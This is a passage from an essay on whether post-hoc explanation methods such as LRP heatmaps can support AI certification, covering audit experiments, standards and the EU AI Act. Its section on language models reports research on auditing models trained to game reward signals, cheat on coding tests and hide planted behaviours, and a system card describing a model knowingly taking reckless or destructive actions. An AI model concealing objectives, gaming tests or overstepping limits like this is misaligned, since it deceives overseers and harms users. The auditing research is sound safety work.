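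An auditor who doesn't know about the tag may only have pictures without it, so Adebayo and colleagues also compared the heatmaps of faulty and sound models on clean pictures. For hand X-rays, the similarity was 0.75 with Guided Backpropagation and between 0.35 and 0.39 with the other three methods. They conclude that the methods give no warning of an unknown tag. By their own rule of thumb, though, a value below 0.4 means weak similarity, so the heatmaps from those three methods did differ. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, a response from the same year (2022), also compares explanations of faulty and sound models and argues that some methods may detect unknown spurious correlations. It is doubtful that this helps in practice, because an auditor seldom has a sound version of the model for comparison, and the electrocardiogram study found that heatmaps differ considerably even between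 equally good networks.

Adebayo and colleagues then asked 200 people to rate how likely they were to recommend a dog-breed classifier for deployment, from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"). About half of the participants had trained a model before. The researchers warned only some of them about possible spurious signals. The table gives the median ratings.

| Explanation shown | Sound model, no warning | Faulty model, no warning | Sound model, warning | Faulty model, warning |
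|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| SmoothGrad heatmaps | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Concept scores (TCAV) | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Most influential training pictures | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Without a warning, no group rejected the faulty model, so Adebayo and colleagues consider the methods ineffective. This seems slightly harsh, because people who saw heatmaps or concept scores rated the faulty model a point below the sound one, while people who saw no explanation rated them the same. Still, a neutral rating would not keep a faulty product off the market. The median rating fell below 3 only among people who had both a warning and TCAV, which measures how much a model depends on a concept the user names.

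Casper, Li and colleagues (2023) did include LRP in *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools*. They planted 12 faults in a standard image classifier. For example, a smiley emoji anywhere in the picture made the network classify it as "bullfrog" 95.8% of the time. For faults triggered by a pasted patch, they gave 16 attribution methods pictures that contained the patch and measured how well each heatmap matched its position. Only occlusion consistently beat the baseline, which was an edge detector. Five other methods did modestly better than the baseline on average, and LRP was not among them. Casper and colleagues used ready-made versions of every method from a software library, so a carefully chosen mixture of LRP rules might have done better. But their test was much easier than an audit, because every picture already contained the patch.

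Casper and colleagues were mainly interested in feature synthesis, which constructs a picture that triggers a given answer and so doesn't require any examples of the fault. They showed the output of nine such methods to 1,000 people, who had to pick the trigger from eight options, so guessing would be right 12.5% of the time. No single method got people above 50% on average, and none worked for faults triggered by the style of the whole picture, such as a wood-grain texture. Real auditors don't get a list of eight options. Casper and colleagues also note that planted faults are probably easier to find than real ones, because training ties the trigger so strongly to the answer.

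One of their new methods found faults that nobody had planted. It searches a large collection of photographs for patches that the network represents internally much like the constructed triggers. For example, it found that adding a cat to a picture can make a network mistake a photocopier for a printer. A person can understand this result and check it by pasting cats into more pictures of photocopiers.

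Queries alone may also be enough to find planted flaws. *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model through queries* (2026) tests this in a blinded experiment with GPT-6 Astra as the auditor. The auditor's only tool is a calculator that also returns the audited model's output for any input. In a side experiment, the auditor also gets the weights of two neural networks. Neither network has a planted flaw, so the comparison can reveal false alarms but cannot show whether access to the weights helps to find flaws.

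### From pixels to neurons

A heatmap shows where in a picture the evidence lies, but not what the network recognised there. Samek's group has since turned to component-level explanation, which describes what an internal part of a model, such as a neuron, represents and how the model uses it. Their first step was Concept Relevance Propagation (CRP), which extends LRP. It keeps the scores that LRP gives to hidden neurons and can trace one neuron's relevance back to the inputs separately. In the two-input network from the first section, the basic rule gave h2 a relevance of 1, which CRP would split into 2 for x1 and −1 for x2. An ordinary heatmap adds these amounts to those from h1.

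With CRP, a person has to work out what each neuron represents, which is impractical for thousands of neurons. *Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens* (Dreyer, Berend and colleagues, 2025) automates this with a second model. For each neuron, SemanticLens collects the pictures in a dataset that activate it most and uses CRP to crop them to the relevant region. Thirty pictures per neuron were enough in the experiments on ImageNet, a large photo collection. SemanticLens then passes the crops to a model such as CLIP, which converts pictures and text into vectors so that the vector for a photograph of a dog is close to the vector for the word "dog". The average of the crops' vectors represents the neuron.

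An auditor can now search the network by typing a word such as "watermark". The software scores each neuron by its cosine similarity to the typed text, which measures how closely their vectors point in the same direction, minus its similarity to an empty text. It then ranks the neurons by score. To label neurons, the software compares each one with a prepared list of labels and assigns the closest, or none if no label fits better than the empty text.

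For a full audit, the auditor writes one list of valid concepts and one of spurious concepts. Each neuron n then gets a score for each list. For the valid list V, it is

a(n) = max over v in V of [s(v, n) − s(empty, n)]

where s is the cosine similarity. CRP adds how relevant the neuron is to the answer. Ideally, every relevant neuron has a positive score on the valid list and a negative one on the spurious list.

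Unlisted faults would be among the neurons that match neither list. When Dreyer and colleagues examined a standard network's neurons for the class "ox", their software narrowed the search to several that fitted no label. The researchers inspected these by hand and found that they responded to Indian people, palm trees and watermarks, which often appear in the training pictures of oxen. They then generated pictures with such features but no ox. A person, a cart or palm trees alone had little effect, but when all three appeared together, "ox" was among the network's top five answers more than half the time.

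The melanoma audit was closer to a check for known faults. Dreyer and colleagues examined a VGG-16 network that separates melanoma from other skin lesions, using a version of CLIP trained on skin images as the second model. They took the valid concepts from the ABCDE rule that dermatologists use (asymmetry, border, colour, diameter, evolving), and the spurious ones, such as rulers, plasters, hairs and reddened skin, from earlier studies of the same problem. They found neurons for several of the spurious concepts. Red skin and blue plasters counted strongly towards "not melanoma", and rulers were slightly more relevant to "melanoma".

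The researchers tried removing the 40 neurons, out of 512 in the second-to-last layer, that they had labelled as spurious. Separately, they tried retraining the network with artefacts pasted at random into the training pictures. Both repairs improved accuracy on clean pictures, with accuracy on melanomas rising from 71.4% to as much as 72.8%. But tinting pictures of harmless lesions red still reduced the accuracy of the network without the 40 neurons by over 20%. Only retraining made the network much less sensitive to the tint. The researchers' audit correctly identified red skin as a problem, but the labelled neurons evidently did not account for all of the network's reliance on it, so an auditor would have been wrong to approve the network because those neurons were gone.

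SemanticLens also depends on the second model, CLIP. If CLIP represents an artefact poorly, the neuron that detects it may get a misleading label or none. Dreyer and colleagues compared their measures of how clear, similar or mixed neurons are with the judgements of more than 200 people, and found correlations above 0.74. These correlations are evidence of plausibility, because they show that the measures largely match how people perceive the example pictures. But a neuron's 30 strongest examples may not be typical of what it does the rest of the time.

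Neurons that encode several concepts are also hard to label. Suppose half of a neuron's examples show dogs and half show wheels, and CLIP's vectors for the two are at right angles. The average vector then has a cosine similarity of only 0.71 to each, and the neuron may end up without a label. Dreyer and colleagues can detect such neurons by splitting the examples into two clusters and comparing them, but somebody must still work out what each neuron does. They found several in a VGG-16 trained on ImageNet, which has the same design as the melanoma network.

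The problem is worse in vision transformers, which apply the architecture behind language models to images. Their neurons tend to be less clear and more mixed. CRP was also unavailable for them, so Dreyer and colleagues cropped the examples using enlarged maps of where each neuron was active. These maps are a rougher guide to what a neuron responded to, and they are used in the first step, on which all the others depend.

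### Looking inside language models

One response to mixed neurons is the sparse autoencoder, a separate network that represents a model's activations as a large set of features, only a few of which are active at a time. Researchers now use it, with other white-box tools, to search language models for hidden behaviours. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks and colleagues trained a model to seek high training scores in unintended ways, then had four teams look for this objective without knowing what it was. Three teams found it, but that result alone doesn't show how much white-box access helped, because the exercise also used techniques that only require sampling text from the model.

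Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) test each tool separately in *AuditBench*. They built 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, an open-weight language model. In each version they planted one of 14 behaviours, such as flattery or a subtle preference for Russia's geopolitical interests, and they trained the models not to admit it. An agent based on another language model, Claude Haiku 4.5, investigated each version 16 times with each tool. It could name ten possible behaviours at the end of a run, and the run counted as a success if one of them was right.

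With ordinary chat alone, the agent succeeded in 35.5% of runs. The best tools were black-box ones in which a helper model wrote many varied prompts:

| Tool added to ordinary chat | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Continuing raw text, with helper model | 58.0% |
| Writing the user's next message, with helper model | 53.2% |
| Completing a reply the auditor has begun, with helper model | 51.6% |
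| Steering activations towards honesty (white-box) | 22.3% |

The effect of the white-box tools depended on how the researchers had trained the models. On the easiest group, which had learned the behaviour from documents describing it, the five white-box tools raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. On models that had learned from example conversations, they made hardly any difference. On models given a stronger form of training against admitting the behaviour, they lowered the success rate by 3 to 4 percentage points. Black-box tools also performed poorly, and in the hardest group no tool beat ordinary chat by more than 2.1 points.

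In some cases, looking inside the model clearly helped. For a model with a bias against AI regulation, the agent succeeded in 1 of 16 runs with chat alone and in 8 with a sparse autoencoder, which surfaced features about governance and regulation. It succeeded in 14 with activation oracles, which are language models trained to describe another model's activations in words, but in 15 with each of two black-box tools. For a model that cheated on coding tests, the autoencoder found features for the input and output formats of programming contests, yet the agent never guessed the behaviour. Participants in the dog-breed study also had evidence that they didn't turn into a diagnosis. Sheshadri and colleagues expect better agents to make better use of the tools.

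*Pando* (2026) compares white-box tools with an equal budget of questions to the model. When the model explains its own behaviour faithfully, questioning it works at least as well as every white-box method. White-box access helps only when those explanations are missing or unfaithful, and then mainly through gradient-based attribution, which is related to the methods in the 2021 white paper. This narrow advantage may be important because an auditor usually can't know in advance whether the explanations are faithful.

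All of these results depend on how researchers build the test models. In *How to train your model organism* (2026), questioning was better at finding a planted bias in models that put the bias into words more often (correlation 0.79). A benchmark full of such models will therefore favour questioning. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) adds that it is unclear whether tools that succeed with planted behaviours also succeed with naturally arising ones, which are what auditors look for.

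Developers already apply these tools to natural behaviours before release. In its June 2026 system card for Mythos 5, the report that accompanies the model, Anthropic writes that the model sometimes still takes reckless or destructive actions in pursuit of a user's goals. Its interpretability analyses indicate that the model is aware at the time that these actions are transgressive. The actions are visible without white-box access, but the analyses add a claim about the model's internal state during the action, which questioning the model afterwards could hardly settle. Because nobody planted this behaviour, there is no known correct answer to check that claim against.

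## Can an explanation count as evidence for a certificate?

The case against basing a certificate on post-hoc explanations runs as follows:

1. A certificate requires correct and reproducible evidence, and a pass mark to judge it by.
2. The provider usually produces the evidence and gains from a good result.
3. Post-hoc explanations leave whoever produces them free to choose the method and its settings.
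4. Explanations therefore cannot carry a certificate on their own.

The conclusion seems right, but some of the premises are weaker than they look.

### Correct, reproducible, and measured against a threshold

Accreditation, which checks that certifiers are competent and impartial, lets countries recognise each other's certificates. Kuch and Kirmes, who work at Germany's national accreditation body, explain in *AI Certification* that this only works if two certifiers who examine the same product reach comparable results. Certifiers therefore need reproducible evidence, which requires an agreed quantity to measure, a standard procedure for measuring it and a threshold. Kuch and Kirmes find that AI lacks these even for robustness and for bias in datasets. They also distinguish the tests a provider uses during development from a certifier's tests, which have to work in the same way on many different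 systems.

A heatmap can meet part of this demand. With fixed rules, LRP always gives the same scores for the same model and input. Correctness is much harder to establish, because there is no agreed measure of faithfulness and no obvious pass mark. Suppose a scheme required 85% of the relevance to fall on the pedestrian, the average share that LRP put on the right object in the benchmark by Arras and colleagues. A braking system that also took account of the zebra crossing might fail, although it would probably be better.

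In *certAInty*, a Swiss certification scheme, Denzel, Forster and colleagues (2025) identify 95 techniques for measuring attributes such as explainability and robustness. A certifier still needs a reason to choose one technique over another and a threshold at which the product fails.

Requiring a pass mark for every piece of evidence is too strict, though. According to Kuch and Kirmes, certifiers have to assess complex models such as deep neural networks indirectly, by auditing how the provider manages its AI systems and by monitoring the product in use. Kuch and Kirmes call certificates for AI management systems the only available "trust anchor" for such models. Auditing a management system doesn't produce a score for the model. Explanations could be part of this audit, with the auditor checking that the provider had searched its heatmaps for shortcuts, recorded the settings and followed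 up on what it found. This would be useful evidence that the provider is careful, but it would not show that the model is sound.

### Whose explanation it is

The premise about the provider's interests comes mainly from *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts* (Bordt, Finck and colleagues, 2022), which distinguishes cooperative contexts, where everyone involved wants the same thing, from adversarial ones, where interests conflict. Developers debugging their own model are in a cooperative context, and so, mostly, are a company and the doctors who help it build a system for detecting skin cancer. In an adversarial context, a bank may have to explain a loan refusal to an applicant who wants to contest it, and the bank gains nothing from an explanation that helps the applicant win.

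A method that produces three conflicting explanations can be useful to a developer, who can investigate all three, but harmful to an applicant, who sees only the one the bank chose to send.

Certification falls somewhere between the two. A carmaker wants its certificate, but it also wants to avoid crashes, and it will pay for the recall if they happen. The conflict is sharper when a fault harms other people instead. If a hiring tool wrongly rejects older applicants, the vendor may never hear about it. How far a certifier can trust the provider's explanations therefore depends partly on the product, which the general argument ignores. Several research groups have shown that providers can manipulate post-hoc explanations.

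### The freedom to choose

Even an honest provider has to make choices that affect the explanation. Bordt and colleagues identify four: the explanation method, its parameters, the exact model, and the reference data that some methods compare the input with.

The effect of the reference data is easy to work out by hand. Suppose a bank's model adds an applicant's income and savings, both in thousands of euros, and the applicant has an income of 30 and savings of 5. For a model this simple, SHAP gives each feature a score equal to the applicant's value minus the average in the reference data.

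| Reference data | Average income | Average savings | Score for income | Score for savings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All applicants | 40 | 10 | −10 | −5 |
| Applicants from the same town | 31 | 12 | −1 | −7 |

Compared with all applicants, this person was refused mainly because of a low income, but compared with the neighbours, the problem was savings. Both comparisons are reasonable and correctly calculated.

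The explanation also depends on the choice of model. On a diabetes dataset, Bordt and colleagues trained a linear regression and a random forest (a large collection of decision trees) that agreed on 94% of their predictions. Even when the two models agreed on a patient, their SHAP explanations could differ. Counterfactual explanations, which name a change that would have reversed the decision, give the provider even more options to choose from. For a typical black-box model trained on a German credit dataset, the researchers found more than 100 counterfactual explanations for each person.

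These experiments are small, use tabular data, and don't cover heatmaps. But LRP users have a similar freedom because they choose a rule for each layer. In the two-input network from the first section, that choice alone doubled one input's score.

A standard could remove much of this freedom by fixing the method, the settings and the reference data in advance. Bordt and colleagues would object that no correct explanation exists to justify the choice. This objection isn't decisive, because certifiers already use conventions. Laboratories measure a car's fuel consumption over a prescribed driving cycle, although no cycle is the true one. However, every driving cycle measures fuel use, whereas two attribution methods may measure different things. Even under a standard, the provider could still choose, from equally accurate models, the one with the most presentable explanations.

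The other way to remove the freedom is for the examiner to test the system. Bordt and colleagues consider an examiner who can only send inputs to the system, and one who also has the source code and training data. They advise both to ignore the provider's explanations and test the decisions directly, because "Once we have querying access, the explanations are useless". For example, the examiner could use their own dataset to compare approval rates between groups of applicants.

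This conclusion is convincing for the provider's explanations, but it would be wrong for explanations in general, because they can raise a suspicion that prompts a direct test, as a heatmap did with the copyright tag. Bordt and colleagues leave room for this by allowing the examiner's tests to resemble explanation algorithms, provided that the examiner designs and runs them.

In that case, the follow-up experiment with the sports car would persuade a certifier, because anyone can repeat it, whatever they think of LRP. An examiner could refuse a certificate based on that experiment. Granting one because the heatmaps look fine is much riskier, since attribution methods have often missed or misreported faults that researchers had planted.

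### The BSI's paper of January 2025

Germany's cybersecurity agency, the BSI, takes a similar position. Its paper *Explainable Artificial Intelligence in an Adversarial Context* (2025) accepts that explanation methods help researchers discover knowledge and companies improve their models, but questions whether they can be used securely and reliably in assessment procedures and digital consumer protection. The paper covers only post-hoc explanations. Silicon Saxony, a German technology industry association, mentions two of the problems in its summary: different methods give different explanations of the same decision, and people can manipulate the results. It adds that developing standardised methods remains a challenge.

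This is less of a change from the 2021 white paper than it seems, because that paper already left explanations out of its examples of safety evidence. The audience is new. The BSI wants to warn the experts on the committees working out how to apply the EU's AI Act, who could make heatmaps part of a standard.

### What certifiers and researchers expect

In *The Contribution of XAI for the Safe Development and Certification of AI*, Fresz, Göbels and colleagues (2024) held qualitative interviews with 15 experts in explainable AI and certification. Some expected explanations to have only a minor influence on certification, while the others would accept an explanation as one piece of evidence among many. Almost all doubted that explainability can be measured.

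The two camps disagree less than it seems, since neither would let an explanation decide whether a system is certified. Fifteen interviews are too few to show how common each view is among certifiers, and they collected expectations rather than test results. They are more informative about working practice. According to Fresz and colleagues, certifiers currently assume that the evidence a provider submits is correct. For a log of crash tests, this mostly means assuming that the provider is honest. But an honest provider can compute a heatmap exactly as the manual prescribes and still submit something false about the model. The argument against relying on explanations therefore holds even if every provider is trustworthy.

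A short follow-up by Fresz, Brajovic and Huber, also called *AI Certification*, reports that the experts had used many explanation methods, sometimes with success, especially as a way for specialists to communicate with each other. The methods tended to fail when the relationships in the data were unknown or too complex, which is when a certifier would most like help. Fresz and colleagues conclude that explanations can reveal errors such as biases but can't fully answer whether a model is safe to use. They expect certification to rest mainly on an analysis of how the provider built the system.

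Explanations can still make a product safer. A provider that discovers from a heatmap that its model relies on a copyright tag, or on a ruler in pictures of melanomas, can retrain the model before anybody gets hurt. Retraining helps even if there is no metric for the heatmap, and a method that finds only some of the faults is still worth running. This is a good argument for explanations, but it is about development. It gives the provider a reason to use them and the certifier a reason to ask whether the provider did.

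In an interview published by Plattform Lernende Systeme, a German expert platform on AI, Wojciech Samek argues that understanding the function and quality of every neuron makes it possible to check models systematically and automatically, for example to test whether a skin cancer model follows the ABCDE rule. Such a check could have a pass mark, which would answer the objection that nobody can measure explainability. It would also have to be complete. In the SemanticLens audit of a melanoma network, the network remained sensitive to red skin even after the researchers removed every neuron they had labelled as spurious, so the absence of neurons labelled as spurious is not yet a reason to approve a model.

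### What audit schemes ask for

Existing schemes mostly treat explainability as something for the provider to consider and document. BSI's *Criteria Catalogue for AI Cloud Services* (AIC4) covers explainability in two criteria, EX-01 and EX-02. The provider must systematically analyse whether its machine learning service needs to be explainable and, if so, take suitable measures. The audit report records the need, the measures and their limitations, and customers decide whether that is enough for their purposes.

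A provider could thus satisfy the criteria by arguing well that its service needs no explanations at all. The BSI says it took this approach because the extent to which auditors can examine explainability is "an open question". AIC4 is voluntary, and no certification procedure exists for it. The BSI has decided not to update the current version while international work on test criteria and methods continues.

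BSI's *Test Criteria Catalogue for AI Systems in Finance* (2025) is more practical, with suggested methods and tools for testing both the system and its documents against the criteria. The consultancy d-fine counts almost 100 criteria in ten areas, one of which is transparency and traceability. According to iason, another consultancy, an initial questionnaire tailors the examination to the system, and institutions can use the catalogue for self-assessment as well as external audits. A bank that examines its own credit model has both problems Bordt and colleagues describe, because it chooses the explanation and also evaluates it.

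ISO 21448, a standard for road vehicles, covers hazards that arise even though nothing has broken, as when a camera system misreads an unusual scene. Fresz and colleagues point to its advice on analysing the interpretability of machine learning models. Explanations suit this kind of analysis because an engineer can use them to look for the reasons behind a misreading, without anyone having to score the heatmap.

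TÜV Austria's 2025 audit framework relies mainly on statistics instead. The provider has to give a statistical definition of the domain in which the system will work. The framework sets minimum performance according to the risk, and testers check it on data sampled independently from that domain. This kind of evidence meets all of Kuch and Kirmes's criteria. Suppose the requirement is an error rate below 1%, with 95% confidence. A model that errs in 1% of cases would answer 299 independent test cases without a mistake about 5% of the time, so 299 correct answers out of 299 are enough to pass. If the model makes one mistake, the testers need 473 cases. Another laboratory can repeat the calculation, and it doesn't matter who gains from the result as long as the sampling is honest.

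The weakness is in the definition of the domain. The horse classifier would do well on photographs from the same source as its training pictures, because some of them carry the same copyright tag. If customers' photographs have no tags, the sample came from the wrong domain. The statistics can't reveal this, but a heatmap that highlights the corner of the picture might. Examiners could use explanations to help decide which conditions the test data should vary. The tests would supply the evidence, so nobody would have to certify the explanations themselves.

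### What the EU AI Act requires

The AI Act entered into force in August 2024. It classes some uses of AI as high-risk, including hiring, credit scoring, biometric identification and safety components in products such as medical devices. Article 13 requires providers to make high-risk systems transparent enough for the organisations that use them to interpret the output and use it appropriately. Bordt and colleagues analysed a draft with nearly the same wording and concluded that it requires transparency about how a system works, but not necessarily an explanation in the computer scientist's sense. A provider could probably comply with good instructions and documentation, without computing explanations such as heatmaps.

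Article 86 of the final Act goes further, but for a different audience. It gives people significantly affected by a decision based on a high-risk system the right to an explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. *Project Enlightenment 4.0* (Hospes, Müller and colleagues, 2025), a report for the Austrian government, examines this right. Such explanations belong to the adversarial context in its purest form, as when a bank explains to an applicant why it refused them.

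An explanation that satisfies one legal duty may not satisfy another. *How should AI decisions be explained?* (2024) compares several legal bases in European law and finds that they require explanations with different properties. Current methods are weakest on correctness and on estimates of how confident one can be in an explanation, both of which a certifier would need.

Article 43 sets out how a provider shows that a high-risk system complies. For most of the listed uses, including hiring and credit, the provider assesses its own system and declares the result, so there is no certificate in the usual sense. Independent assessors, called notified bodies, mainly assess some biometric systems and products that already needed outside approval. Under Annex VII, the notified body audits the provider's quality management system and inspects the technical documentation.

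The same annex lets the notified body examine the training and test data, but the body can demand the trained model and its parameters only after all other reasonable ways of verifying compliance have proved insufficient. LRP and most component-level tools don't work without that access. In ordinary cases, the provider would therefore run them and the assessor would read the results, an arrangement in which explanations are least trustworthy as evidence.

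The text adopted in 2024 applied these requirements to the listed uses from 2 August 2026 and to AI in regulated products a year later. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them, to December 2027 and August 2028 at the latest, because the supporting standards were behind schedule. Those standards are important because, as Fresz, Brajovic and Huber point out, the Act itself has little technical detail. Some international standards are also unfinished. DAkkS, the German accreditation body, reports that ISO/IEC 42006, on the bodies that certify AI management systems, has been published, but it expects ISO/IEC 42007, on conformity assessment for AI, in late 2027. ISO/IEC 42006 covers the assessment of organisations, where explanations are least needed.

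### Models that need no separate explanation

Providers can avoid this problem by building a model that people can read directly. In a small decision tree, an examiner can follow the path from an applicant's data to the refusal without relying on a separate explanation that might misrepresent the model. Bordt and colleagues think that anyone who wants to leave the operator of a black box no discretion must forbid the black box and require interpretable or otherwise constrained models. The experts in the Fresz interviews also saw more promise for certification in formal verification and in systems that are transparent by design, such as neuro-symbolic systems, which combine neural networks with explicit rules.

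A readable model, such as a decision tree, is a realistic option for credit scoring, where the inputs are a few dozen meaningful quantities. It is much less realistic for recognising pedestrians, because a tree that works on raw pixels would be either inaccurate or far too large to read. Examiners can also misjudge the features of a readable model. The sensor model x1 − x2 is a single subtraction, but an examiner could still wrongly object to its suppressor variable.
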